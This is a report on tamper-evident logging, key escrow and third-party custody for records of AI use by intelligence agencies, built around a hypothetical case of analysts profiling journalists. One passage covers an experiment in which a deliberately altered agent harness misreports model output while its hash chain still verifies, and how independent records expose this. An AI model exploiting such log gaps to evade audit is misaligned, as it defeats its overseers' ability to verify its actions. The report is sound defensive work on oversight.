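Someone who breaks into a logging machine may steal the key that authenticates its entries, and could then forge entries with old dates. Schneier and Kelsey prevented this in 1998 by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted computer elsewhere share a starting key, A_0. Each time the machine writes an entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication code, then derives the next key and erases the old one:

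A_(j+1) = H(A_j)

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives just after entry 500 gets the key for entry 501 but can't work out the earlier keys to forge entries 1 to 500. The trusted computer still has A_0, from which it can derive every key and check the whole log. When the log ends, the machine writes a closing entry and destroys the last key so that nobody can cut off the final entries and present the rest as complete.

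The intruder can write anything from entry 501 onwards. Kelsey later cautioned, in a message quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". The method also depends on the machine erasing its old keys. An agency that owns the machine could save a copy of A_0 on the first day and rewrite the log whenever it liked. Changing keys therefore protects well against a foreign hacker, but hardly at all against the agency's leaders unless outsiders also receive regular hashes.

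### Witnesses

Even regular deposits can fail if the custodian keeps two logs. The custodian could give the root of one to the court and the root of the other to a parliamentary committee, and each log would pass every check when checked alone. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, checking a single log never exposed a second version, but comparing the second version with the deposited roots always did.

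Certificate Transparency, which protects web browsing, faces this problem on a very large scale. A browser uses a certificate, issued by one of many certification authorities, to check that it has reached a genuine website. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs of these certificates, which anyone can inspect for suspicious ones. According to *Right to History* (2026), the logs now protect billions of certificates. Users don't have to trust the logs' operators, because the logs are Merkle trees that anyone can check. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) proposes ways for browsers and auditors to share the data they receive from each log, to stop an operator from showing different versions to different people.

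An agency's log would need only a few witnesses. Each evening, the agency could send that day's signed root to a court, an inspector general and the vendor, who would compare their copies each month. Two different signed roots for the same day would prove that the agency had kept two logs. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log is not tamper-evident if nobody audits it, and they assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. Witnesses who all answer to the same minister may not satisfy that assumption.

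### Why a valid log can still be false or incomplete

Developers have begun to apply these methods to AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), for example, seals the record of an agent's whole session with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log. The seal shows that nobody has changed the record since the software wrote it, but not that the record was true or complete when written.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with coding agents in *Hearsay*. The software that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log. They gave one harness a hash chain and then made it misreport the model's output. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed its check all 28 times.

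Logs can also omit events without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs. The FBI similarly failed to record searches of its Section 702 data, and a hash chain would not have revealed them.

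Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that an auditor who has only an agency's own records can never confirm that every prompt had approval, however strong the cryptography. Suppose the agency's log contains two prompts, both properly approved. The entries, signatures and deposited hashes would be identical if the agency had also sent a third prompt without approval and never logged it. But one unapproved prompt is enough to disprove the claim that every prompt had approval, if the auditor has a complete record of approvals.

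Confirming that a log is complete requires a record kept by someone the agency doesn't control. In Zhao's invented example, an AI agent's log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail server shows four. The server's record shows that an email is missing from the log, but not who sent it, because a person might have used the same account.

Dai and colleagues tested such a second record. They placed software between the harness and the model to copy every message, and separately recorded which programs the agent ran and which files it changed. Comparing these records with the harness's log exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. AI models and people who read only the harness's log did much worse. The most reliable AI model noticed 49% of the alterations in an earlier set, and panels of three people noticed 37%.

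Whoever ran the experiment controlled the second log and could have rewritten it. But the model's vendor kept its own copies of all 708 model calls in the set, and they matched the second log exactly. This is good evidence that a vendor's copy can serve as the independent record, at least for short coding tasks. The vendor would not have these copies under zero data retention.

A second copy of the messages doesn't prove that they were true. In another test, the harness changed a software test's result from fail to pass before sending it to the model, so the false result appeared in both logs. Only the separate record of the programs that had run showed that the result was false. An agency could deceive its vendor in the same way by giving the model forged telephone records, which the vendor's log would then reproduce exactly.

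### Ways to expose missing entries

The simplest method is to number the entries. If entry 4,117 is followed by 4,119, entry 4,118 is missing. But when the agency's own software assigns the numbers, a prompt it never logs gets no number and leaves no gap. It is better for the vendor's server to number each answer. The court would then know which entries were missing, not only how many.

A logger can also sign an entry every minute to record that nothing has happened. If these entries go straight to an outsider, an hour without an entry suggests that somebody switched the logger off. The intruders in Vodafone's switches suspended the log while they worked, and a remote monitor might have noticed. Someone has to watch for missing entries, though, and the logger could keep recording no activity while an analyst reached the model by another route.

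Signed receipts are more useful because they can expose changes as well as omissions. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes them for settling bills. For each model call, the vendor signs a receipt containing a fingerprint of the result, and both sides keep the receipt. If it also contained a fingerprint of the prompt, the vendor could store receipts for years without storing any of the agency's text. A court could later check each prompt and answer in the agency's log against the vendor's receipts. This would largely solve the problem of rewritten entries in a divided log, while giving the vendor little more than it already needs for billing.

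Receipts can also cover tool calls. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs an agent signs a receipt for each call, which exposes invented and omitted calls. In CE-0209, the analyst's agency could suppress receipts from its own software, so the border authority that runs the travel database would be a better signer.

These methods depend on who runs the server. If the agency runs the model itself, as the Pentagon's platforms do with Claude, the agency's own machine signs the receipts.

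Secure hardware might help, because some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what happens inside. The processor can also sign a statement of which program is running there. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses this in a design for public agencies that assess grant applications with AI. The protected area signs a record of the model, the instructions, the application and the output, and the signed record is then added to a Merkle log. An unsuccessful applicant's lawyer could check that the agency had used the approved model and hadn't changed the result afterwards.

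The program inside could also withhold an answer until an outside log had confirmed receipt of the entry. An analyst would then have no reason to bypass the log, because doing so would mean getting no answer. Certificate Transparency aims for a similar effect by having browsers eventually reject certificates that aren't in a log.

The agency could get around this by running another model on ordinary hardware. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who suggest secure hardware as future work, warn that someone might steal the processor's signing key or find a leak outside the protected area. Crosby and Wallach note that such systems must resist an attacker with complete physical access, and an intelligence agency would have that access to machines in its own building. Commanders would also object to a model that stops working whenever the connection to the log fails. The program could let entries queue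 during an outage, but then the agency could create outages on purpose.

### What the methods cost

Most of these methods have acceptable overhead. The figures below come from prototypes and tests, some of which used artificial data.

| Method | Source | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, Merkle tree and deposits | Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log |
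| Second log outside the harness | Dai and colleagues | At least 1.08 times the size of the logs it checks; 2.78 times as actually stored |
| Append-only memory in secure hardware | *Right to History*, citing an earlier system | About 4% extra running cost |
| Evidence of which model answered | *IMMACULATE* | About 1 KB per token |

A model often takes seconds to answer, so users would not notice a few extra microseconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues deposited their hashes on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. At one deposit per 100 events, they estimated a cost per 100,000 events of $2.30 on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They recommend using a blockchain when the parties can't agree on a neutral holder. An agency supervised by a court already has a neutral holder, and could send the court its hashes for almost nothing.

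The method in the last row of the table checks only whether a vendor used the model named in the log. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the vendor publishes a hash of the model and saves data about how the model chose each token. An auditor then sends test queries that look like ordinary ones, and the vendor must prove that the right model answered them. For the 1,874-token profile in CE-0209, the extra data would come to about 2 MB, which is far larger than the profile but still easy to store.

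### Public commitments to secret surveillance orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a system designed for a closely related problem. American judges issue many secret orders requiring technology companies to hand over users' data. The judges often seal these orders for a limited time and then forget to unseal them, so the public can't tell how much surveillance there is or whether it follows the rules.

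Under the proposal, judges, agencies and companies post cryptographic commitments on a public ledger that nobody can edit. A commitment fixes the content of a document without revealing it. In the prototype, it is a hash of the document combined with a long random number. Without the random number, someone who suspected that an order named a particular email address could hash likely versions of the order and look for a match.

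The process has three steps:

1. The judge signs an order and posts a commitment to it, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency sends its request to the company and posts a commitment to the request. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the judge's order. Such a proof convinces readers that a statement is true without revealing anything else.
3. The company supplies the data and posts a commitment to its response, with a proof that it gave only what the order covered.

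Frankle and colleagues describe a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their system, a forged order would have no commitment from a judge, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof, and an honest company would have refused the request.

The courts could also publish totals without collecting individual judges' figures in one place. A judge who had issued seven orders against Google would split that number into 12 random-looking shares that add up to seven, and send one share to each of 12 federal appeals courts. Those courts would jointly calculate the national total. As long as one of them stayed honest, nobody could learn any individual judge's figure.

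The prototype was fast enough for this purpose. The appeals courts took less than 20 seconds to compute their part of a sum over 1,000 simulated judges. Questions such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders took tens of minutes in the large tests. A zero-knowledge proof was 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create. An agency could prove that its request matched one of up to 1,000 orders without revealing which one. Checking such a proof took 40 milliseconds for 100 orders and 338 for 1,000.

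Secrecy is harder to guarantee than speed. In a district with few cases, a new commitment might alert a criminal gang just by appearing, so judges might have to post through a higher court or sign anonymously as a group. A permanent public record also gives attackers decades to try to uncover what the commitments hide. For national security cases, Frankle and colleagues recommend commitments whose contents would stay secret even from someone with unlimited computing power.

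Their system also depends on people posting what they actually did. If an agency secretly asks for more than the judge allowed, the company can report it. But if the agency and the company cooperate, they can post nothing, and the ledger will look normal. American carriers cooperated with the NSA in this way after 2001. Frankle and colleagues leave this case to the courts, which should check the ledger whenever prosecutors present such data as evidence. That doesn't help people whose data is never used in court, as is common in intelligence work.

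In 2018 the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges, according to MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*. The published tests used simulated courts and random data, so they show that the mathematics is practical but don't show whether judges and agencies would use the system properly.

An AI vendor could take the company's place in this design. The judge would post a commitment to an order covering case CE-0209, the agency would prove that each batch of prompts fell under it, and the vendor would post a commitment to its receipts. The proof could easily show that the case numbers matched, but it would be much harder to prove mathematically that a prompt about a reporter was really counter-espionage, because that is a matter of judgement.

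### Checking the March prompts in November

Suppose the agency in CE-0209 sends a signed root to the court every evening, and the vendor keeps a signed receipt for each of the 150 prompts. In summer the supervisors hear that a lawsuit is likely, and an administrator changes every "reporter" in the log to "embassy clerk". In November the log no longer matches the roots from March, and the receipts show which prompts and answers the administrator changed.

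The court can now tell whether anyone has altered the records, but it can't recover the original words, because a hash doesn't contain them. It can test a guess at what a prompt said, but the guess would have to get every character right, along with any random number that went into the hash. Even if the judge holds the alteration against the agency, the journalists still won't know what was in their files.

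More careful supervisors would not alter the log, because the March entries already have a case number and an approval. Every hash, receipt and root would then match, and the agency's lawyers could truthfully tell the judge that nobody had tampered with the log.

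## Logs sealed in escrow

Escrow preserves the original words of a log, which a hash can't restore. Software encrypts a complete copy of the log as the agency works, and several key holders must agree before anyone can read it. If someone outside the agency stores this copy, a supervisor who rewrites the agency's own log can't change the copy to match, and anyone who steals the copy can't read it.

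### How sealing works

The arrangement uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt text with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The holders create the pair before the agency starts using the model, give the public key to the logging software and divide the private key among themselves. After that, the process has five steps:

1. An analyst sends a prompt, and the model answers.
2. The software creates a new random key for this entry and encrypts the entry with it.
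3. It encrypts the entry's key with the holders' public key and erases the readable version.
4. It sends the encrypted entry and the encrypted key to a store.
5. If the holders later approve a request, they recover the keys of the entries it covers and nothing else.

Either the agency or a neutral body could hold the encrypted logs. A neutral body is safer, because the agency could delete entries even without being able to read them. It could also replace them, since anyone with the public key can encrypt a false entry. Regularly depositing hashes of the logs would expose a replacement but wouldn't recover the original entries. Encryption also makes it less risky to keep copies in several places.

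In the simplest version of the last step, the holders reassemble the private key, and anyone who copies it then can open the whole log. More elaborate methods let each holder do part of the decryption separately, so the complete key never exists in one place.

### Splitting the key

A threshold scheme splits a key among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer learn nothing. The standard method comes from the cryptographer Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The calculation is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 13 becomes 2. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a straight line:

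f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

| Holder | Position | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x = 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| B | x = 2 | 7 + 6 = 13 | 2 |
| C | x = 3 | 7 + 9 = 16 | 5 |

The key is the value of the line at x = 0. B and C can combine their shares to find that the line rises by 5 − 2 = 3 with each step. Going back two steps from B's share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. B alone learns nothing about the key, because each possible key from 0 to 10 fits exactly one line through B's point, so all eleven remain equally likely.

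Real keys are much larger numbers, but the method is the same. To require three holders, the scheme uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine. Padlocks would be impractical for this. *How to Share a Secret* gives the example of eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

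### How many holders should have to agree

Requiring more holders makes it harder to open the log improperly, but also harder to open it at all. Suppose each of five holders has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a separate 10% chance of being unavailable, for instance because they have lost their share. If the holders are independent of one another, the chance that exactly j of them are corrupt is

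C(5, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(5−j)

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from five. When three must agree, an improper opening takes at least three corrupt holders, and the chance of that is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.9%. A proper request fails if at least three holders are unavailable, which is equally likely.

| Holders who must agree | Chance of improper opening | Chance that a proper request fails |
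|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Three of five looks like a good compromise in the table, which assumes that corrupt holders still cooperate with a proper request. In an inquiry into a state agency, the bigger worry may be a holder who refuses the court in order to protect the agency. If corrupt holders refuse as well, each holder has a 19% chance of not helping, and a proper request to a three-of-five scheme has about a 5% chance of failing.

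Honest experts can lose keys too. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of cryptographers, divided the key to its 2025 online election among three trustees and needed all three to count the votes. Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee lost his key and the association had to void the election. It then decided to require only two of the three, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). With the 10% figures used above, that change would cut the chance of failure from 27% to 3% but raise the chance of improper opening from 0.1% to 3%. The association could hold another vote, but nobody can recreate a lost log of what analysts typed.

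All these figures depend on the holders being independent. Suppose one minister can dismiss three of the five, and there is a 10% chance that the minister is corrupt. If those three always do as the minister wants, the chance of improper opening under a three-of-five rule rises to 10%, nearly 12 times the figure in the table. The minister could also tell them to refuse, which would leave the court with two shares when it needs three. Raising the threshold would make it harder for the minister to open the log, but the minister could still keep it closed just as easily.

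Shared loyalties can have the same effect without any order. Five retired intelligence officers might work for five different bodies but all believe that a court should not read a service's prompts. Checking who could influence three holders at once is therefore more important than adding a sixth or seventh.

### The Clipper chip

The US government tried a split key for telephone calls with the Clipper chip, announced in April 1993. The chip encrypted calls with a strong cipher designed by the NSA, but the government kept a way to decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, split into two parts that were useless separately. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, held one part of each key, and a division of the Treasury held the other.

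To decrypt a suspect's calls, an agency had to send both holders a written request. According to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994), the request had to specify the agency and people involved, the chip's serial number, and the wiretap's legal authority and duration. A lawyer on the investigation also had to assure the holders that the wiretap was lawful. As announced, the procedure relied heavily on assurances from the people requesting the keys.

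NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reports 298 comments on the plan from companies and individuals, nearly all of them opposed. Some argued that the government could not be an independent escrow agent. NIST replied that the choice of agents was a policy question, separate from the technical standard. That may be a fair way to write a standard, but people have little reason to trust an escrow scheme if they don't trust its agents.

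*It Came From Planet Clipper* (Froomkin, 1996) describes further legal weaknesses. Congress had not specifically authorised the release procedures, so the executive branch could change them at any time, perhaps without telling the public. The victim of an illegal wiretap could sue the person who carried it out but apparently had no remedy against the escrow agents, even for negligence. Separate departments held the two halves of each key, but the same president was in charge of both departments.

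The chip also had a technical flaw. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that someone could build a device that worked with ordinary Clipper products and used their strong encryption, but sent escrow data the government could not use. The receiving chip would still accept the data as valid. An agency could similarly seal meaningless or false text in a log, and nobody would find out until a court opened it. The vendor's server should therefore do the sealing wherever possible, and the holders should periodically open a few random entries to check that they are genuine.

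In his retrospective *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) doubts that a better design would have saved Clipper. The growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target for eavesdroppers. Clipper also needed special hardware, while software could encrypt for almost nothing. Only AT&T made a full product with the chip, and that product sold for more than $1,000. By the end of the 1990s the government had given up on escrow and relaxed the export rules it had used to promote it. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists other possible causes of Clipper's failure, including constitutional challenges, conflict with Congress and the industry's fear of losing foreign customers, and notes that researchers have done little to establish how much each mattered.

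The commercial reasons for Clipper's failure mostly don't apply to AI logs. Clipper needed millions of people to buy a product that let their government listen in, while a government can order its own agencies to seal their logs. The cost would probably be manageable too. NIST expected Clipper's escrow system, which was meant for wide public use, to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. But the doubts about who held the keys, and about rules that the executive could rewrite, apply fully to AI logs.

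### Outside access to stockbrokers' records

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives some idea of how outside access works as a routine requirement. It specifies which records broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, must keep. Under the old version, a firm that stored records electronically had to engage an outside party who could access and download them. The outside party signed a promise to the regulators to provide any record the firm failed to produce.

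In 2021 the SEC proposed to drop the requirement for an outside party and have a senior officer of the firm sign instead. Commenters on a related rule had called the requirement outdated and said it "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". NCC Group defended it, arguing that brokers have a clear incentive to cooperate if the regulator has another way to get the records. 17a-4 LLC also defended it, but had business to lose, since it described meeting with its own clients in this role. In its final rule, the SEC (2022) let each firm choose between an outside party and an executive officer, who can appoint up to two deputies and three technical specialists.

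The amendments also let firms keep records in ordinary storage if it has an audit trail from which they can recreate any record that someone modifies or deletes. The old rule required a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. It also required outside custodians to promise copies of the records, which was a problem for cloud companies because they often couldn't read their clients' encrypted files. They can now promise instead to help regulators get access and not to obstruct them. A neutral custodian of a sealed log could make much the same promise, since it could deliver the encrypted entries but not read them.

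The SEC also abolished an option that let firms put their file formats and source code in escrow so that regulators could still interpret the records, and it received no comments on the change. A sealed AI log would need something similar, because a court that decrypts a ten-year-old entry also needs to know what each field means.

Letting an executive officer replace the outsider is reasonable for brokers, because they need their regulators' permission to do business. An intelligence agency has much less to fear from a court. If it appointed one of its own officials to produce the log, that official would report to the people under investigation. NCC Group's argument for an independent way to get the records is therefore stronger for intelligence agencies than for brokers.

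### The case against key escrow

The best-known critique came from eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, when governments were proposing several successors to Clipper. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997) examined the proposals' common features and costs. In the 1998 edition, quoted in Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*, the group called the predictable costs and risks "very substantial" and said that supporters had to prove the benefits were greater. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Abelson and colleagues concluded that mandatory police access would do even more damage than it would have 20 years earlier.

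Their objections concern private communications, and some are much weaker against a sealed log:

| Objection | Does it apply to a sealed AI log? |
|---|---|
| Outsiders or insiders can get at the keys through technical attacks, mistakes or corruption. | Yes. Splitting the key reduces the risk, and a thief would also need the encrypted entries. |
| Developers have to give up "forward secrecy", the practice of discarding keys so that a later breach can't expose old messages. | Partly. An inquiry needs old entries, so somebody must be able to open them. The holders can limit the damage by creating a new key pair every month. |
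| Access has to work across millions of apps and connected services, and the complexity is likely to cause unexpected problems. | Much less. One agency has a limited number of systems to log. |
| Extra cost and inconvenience discourage people from using encryption. | No. Sealing adds encryption to records that might otherwise be readable. |

A sealed log mainly lets a court examine what the state did, unlike escrowed communications and the NSA's call records, which expose ordinary people to the state. Sealing may still retain private details about people named in the prompts for longer.

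Not every expert rejects escrow for communications. Kleppmann (2021), in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, points out that police already get around encryption, without any accountability, by exploiting unpublished software flaws or secretly adding themselves to conversations. He would prefer an explicit access mechanism with safeguards against abuse and undetectable mass surveillance. Critics can object that a mandatory mechanism would weaken security for everyone, including people the police would never have hacked. That objection applies much less to sealed logs, because the prompts already exist in readable form on the agency's or vendor's computers, and sealing a copy doesn't create a new way into anyone's private messages.

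One objection to Clipper does apply to sealed logs. NIST's commenters doubted that criminals would use a phone they knew the government could tap. Similarly, analysts who know that every prompt to one model is sealed could use another model for their most abusive work.

### Designs that make secret access harder

Cryptographers have since looked for forms of escrow that nobody can abuse undetected. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) begins with three weaknesses of ordinary key escrow. The holders must defend extremely valuable keys against foreign states while keeping them ready for use. A thief can use a stolen decryption key without leaving a trace. Human operators have to turn legal documents into technical actions, and they may do it dishonestly.

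In their design, the police need a digital warrant from a judge, but the warrant doesn't decrypt anything until they activate it. To do so, they post information on a public ledger, including a proof that the warrant obeys limits fixed in advance. Three rules control the process, and each could have an equivalent for AI logs:

| Rule | What it decides | Possible version for an AI log |
|---|---|---|
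| Global policy | Whether the system allows this kind of warrant at all | No order may open more than 500 entries |
| Transparency | What the public learns about the warrant | The date and the number of entries, but not the case |
| Scope check | Whether the warrant covers a particular message | The entry is from March and belongs to case CE-0209 |

In *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, Kaptchuk says the mathematics should make the master key unusable if the warrant breaks the policy or there is no audit trail. Abuse would still be possible, but people would find out about it and could replace the keys.

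The design can do this for messages sent after the police activate a warrant. The sender's software encrypts each message twice, once for the recipient and once for the police. The police can open their version only if an active warrant covers the message. Otherwise, that version reveals nothing about the content.

Reading older messages is far harder, because nobody knows at the time of encryption whether a later warrant will cover a message. The usual solution is a master key that opens everything, which brings back the original danger. Green and colleagues describe an alternative in which each message is locked to a statement, such as "a judge approved a warrant for this message and the ledger shows it", and a proof of that statement unlocks it. This technique, called extractable witness encryption, probably can't exist in a fully general form. Green and colleagues also prove that any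 system giving accountable access to old messages would imply some version of it. They suggest that such access may be inherently open to abuse, and stress that they are not proposing a system for real use.

This result is discouraging for sealed logs because inquiries nearly always concern past events. The court in CE-0209, for example, wants entries written eight months before its order. No mathematical method can yet replace trustworthy holders, so any three of the five holders could conspire to open the log without posting a notice.

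Green and colleagues assume that the police can already collect every encrypted message on a telephone network. But a log's encrypted entries can stay in a separate store that records each request for them, so conspiring holders would also need to steal the entries or recruit the store's staff.

An older proposal by Wright and Varia might also suit logs better than wiretaps. It would require police to solve an expensive computing puzzle for each message they decrypt, which would make mass surveillance unaffordable. Green and colleagues doubt that police would tolerate such a cost in legitimate investigations. But a court that needs 150 log entries from last spring can wait a week for them, and the cost would still deter someone from reading the entire log.

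### Conditions for opening the log

The release rules determine whom escrow protects. Clipper's escrow agents could release keys only to authorised government agencies, so even a telephone's owner couldn't get its key. Under the same rule, an agency could open a sealed log to defend itself, but its victims could not. The Horizon prosecutions showed that people can be wrongly convicted when only the accuser can request the evidence. The law should at least let courts, an inspector general and a parliamentary committee request the logs, and let people who believe an agency has targeted them apply to a court for access.

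A sensible rule is for the holders to check that an authorised body issued the order and that it specifies which entries to open, and to leave the merits to the judge. If they could also decide whether an inquiry is wise, three of them would have a political veto over it, and if they checked nothing, a forged order would open the log. The rules should be in a statute, with a deadline for responding and penalties for both careless release and unjustified refusal, because Clipper lacked a specific legal basis and a clear remedy against its agents.

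A request can specify entries only if some details about them remain readable. The time, the case number and a code for the analyst could stay unencrypted, so that a court could ask for everything under CE-0209. If these details were sealed too, the holders might have to open all the logs from March to find 150 prompts. But a foreign spy who saw the readable details could learn when a counter-espionage case began and how busy it was. The details could also mislead the court, because a search by case number would miss any prompts that analysts had entered under a different one.

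Escrow also makes deletion unusually thorough. If three of the five holders destroy their shares at the end of the retention period, nobody can open any copy of the log, including stolen ones. But if three holders destroy their shares too early, the evidence is permanently lost, even though the encrypted files survive. Holders should therefore need a court to confirm that no case is pending before they destroy their shares.

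### Misuse that nobody sees

The biggest drawback of sealing is that nobody can monitor the log for abuse, as vendors and the Justice Department's auditors do with logs they can read. A sealed log helps only after someone learns of possible abuse another way, so escrow is better for accountability after an incident than for abuse resistance. Analysts may be more careful if they know a court could later read their prompts, but the effect is probably small if they don't expect anyone to request the log.

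A classifier could still score each prompt before the software seals it, and the holders could receive a count of high scores. But if the count rose, they would have to open entries to find out why.

The holders could also open a random sample. If they opened 1% of entries, they would have about a 78% chance of seeing at least one of 150 abusive prompts. The ministry's auditors might accept an entry because it has an approved case number, but a reader from outside the ministry might question the words "profile the reporter". The drawback is that someone outside the agency would regularly read secret prompts from legitimate operations, which sealing was supposed to prevent.

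The agency will usually also need a readable copy, because analysts return to earlier answers and engineers have to investigate faults. Escrow protects only the sealed copy, and a foreign service would probably attack the agency's instead. Escrow therefore does little for an agency that worries mainly about spies, but it helps people who may later need to prove what the agency did.

### The journalists' files in escrow

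Suppose the vendor's server in CE-0209 seals every prompt and answer and sends them to a store run by the court. Any three of five holders, acting together, can open the log: the court registry, the national audit office, the chair of a parliamentary committee, the ministry's inspector general and the vendor. In March the analysts build their files, and none of the holders notices. In the summer an administrator rewrites the agency's own log.

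In November the court orders the holders to open all entries under CE-0209. The inspector general refuses, citing secrecy, and the committee's chair has lost their share. The other three holders cooperate, which is the minimum needed to open the entries. The judge can now read the original prompts beside the altered ones, along with the profiles the model wrote. These records show that the analysts knew they were investigating journalists. If the software also sealed each request as the supervisors saw it, the judge can find out whether the supervisors knew too. The log still doesn't establish whether there was a real espionage case.

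If the minister could also dismiss the head of the audit office, that official might refuse as well, leaving the court with two shares and an intact log that it couldn't open.

Even if the holders cooperate, the court reads the prompts eight months late. The profile listed three officials as probable sources in March, and the ministry could have dismissed all of them by summer.

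## Logs held by an independent third party

A custodian who could read the log in CE-0209 might notice the journalists' files in March, but the holders of a sealed log could not see its contents until a court ordered them to open it. Three kinds of body outside the vendor and the agency could read the log: a private company that archives records under contract, a public investigator who takes the records after an incident, and a standing oversight body that can inspect an agency's records at any time.

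### TeleMessage's archive of officials' messages

In spring 2025 Mike Waltz, then President Trump's national security adviser, accidentally revealed at a cabinet meeting that he was using a modified version of the messaging app Signal. Ordinary Signal can delete messages after a set time, but the law requires officials to keep many of theirs. The Israeli company TeleMessage modified Signal and other apps to send a copy of each message to an archive, and sold these versions to the government.

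The government did need an archive. When the Pentagon's inspector general examined Defense Secretary Hegseth's use of ordinary Signal to discuss air strikes in Yemen, some of the messages had already disappeared. The investigators had to rely partly on a transcript in The Atlantic, which had the messages because Waltz had added its editor to the chat by mistake.

TeleMessage's documentation promised end-to-end encryption from the phone to the customer's archive, which would have kept the company from reading the messages. Micah Lee, a journalist and programmer, studied the app's source code for *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials, can access plaintext chat logs* and found that the app sent messages to a server, which looked up the customer's settings and forwarded the messages to a destination such as a Microsoft 365 account. CIRCL's vulnerability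 record, *CVE-2025-47729* (2025), confirms that TeleMessage's system held readable copies.

In May 2025 a hacker stole messages held by TeleMessage. 404 Media's *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked* reported that they included direct messages and group chats from the company's Signal clone and from modified versions of WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat. The hacker did not get the messages of Waltz or other cabinet members, but claimed the break-in took only 15 to 20 minutes, according to TechSpot. One flaw, described in GCVE's *CVE-2025-48927* (2025), exposed a copy of the server's working memory at a web address. A second hacker also targeted TeleMessage, which suspended the service. Later that month the group DDoSecrets released 410 gigabytes of the data, parts of which contained only metadata, to vetted journalists and researchers (Daily Security Review's *TeleMessage Breach Exposes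 U.S. Government Messaging Data, 410GB Archive Published by DDoSecrets*).

On May 12 CISA added the readable copies to its list of flaws that attackers were already using. It gave federal agencies until June 2 to apply the company's fixes or stop using the product (NIST, 2025). It added the memory flaw in July. These entries show that attackers used the flaws, but not what the government lost. Senator Wyden asked the Justice Department to investigate the threat to national security.

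TeleMessage is strong evidence that a customer should not accept an archive's description of its own security. It is weaker evidence against third-party custody in general, because a better-run archive could have encrypted the messages properly. But encryption does not limit the customer's control over a private archive. In Lee's account, the customer's administrator chose where each user's messages went. An archive that takes instructions from the agency gives little protection against the agency's leaders, who could redirect the log in CE-0209 or cancel the contract. The contract would have to forbid early deletion, even at the customer's request, and let a court obtain the log directly.

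### Who takes a flight recorder after an accident

Aviation uses a public investigator. An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude and speed, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores the pilots' conversation, radio calls and background sounds. The airline owns both. After an accident in the United States, the recorders usually go to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone. If the NTSB does not take part, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, can take the voice recorder. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) describes these arrangements.

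The law restricts how cockpit recordings can be disclosed and used. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1114* bars the NTSB from publishing the audio but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. The U.S. Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts* limits what the parties to a lawsuit can obtain. The FAA may not use a recording to fine pilots or act against their licences.

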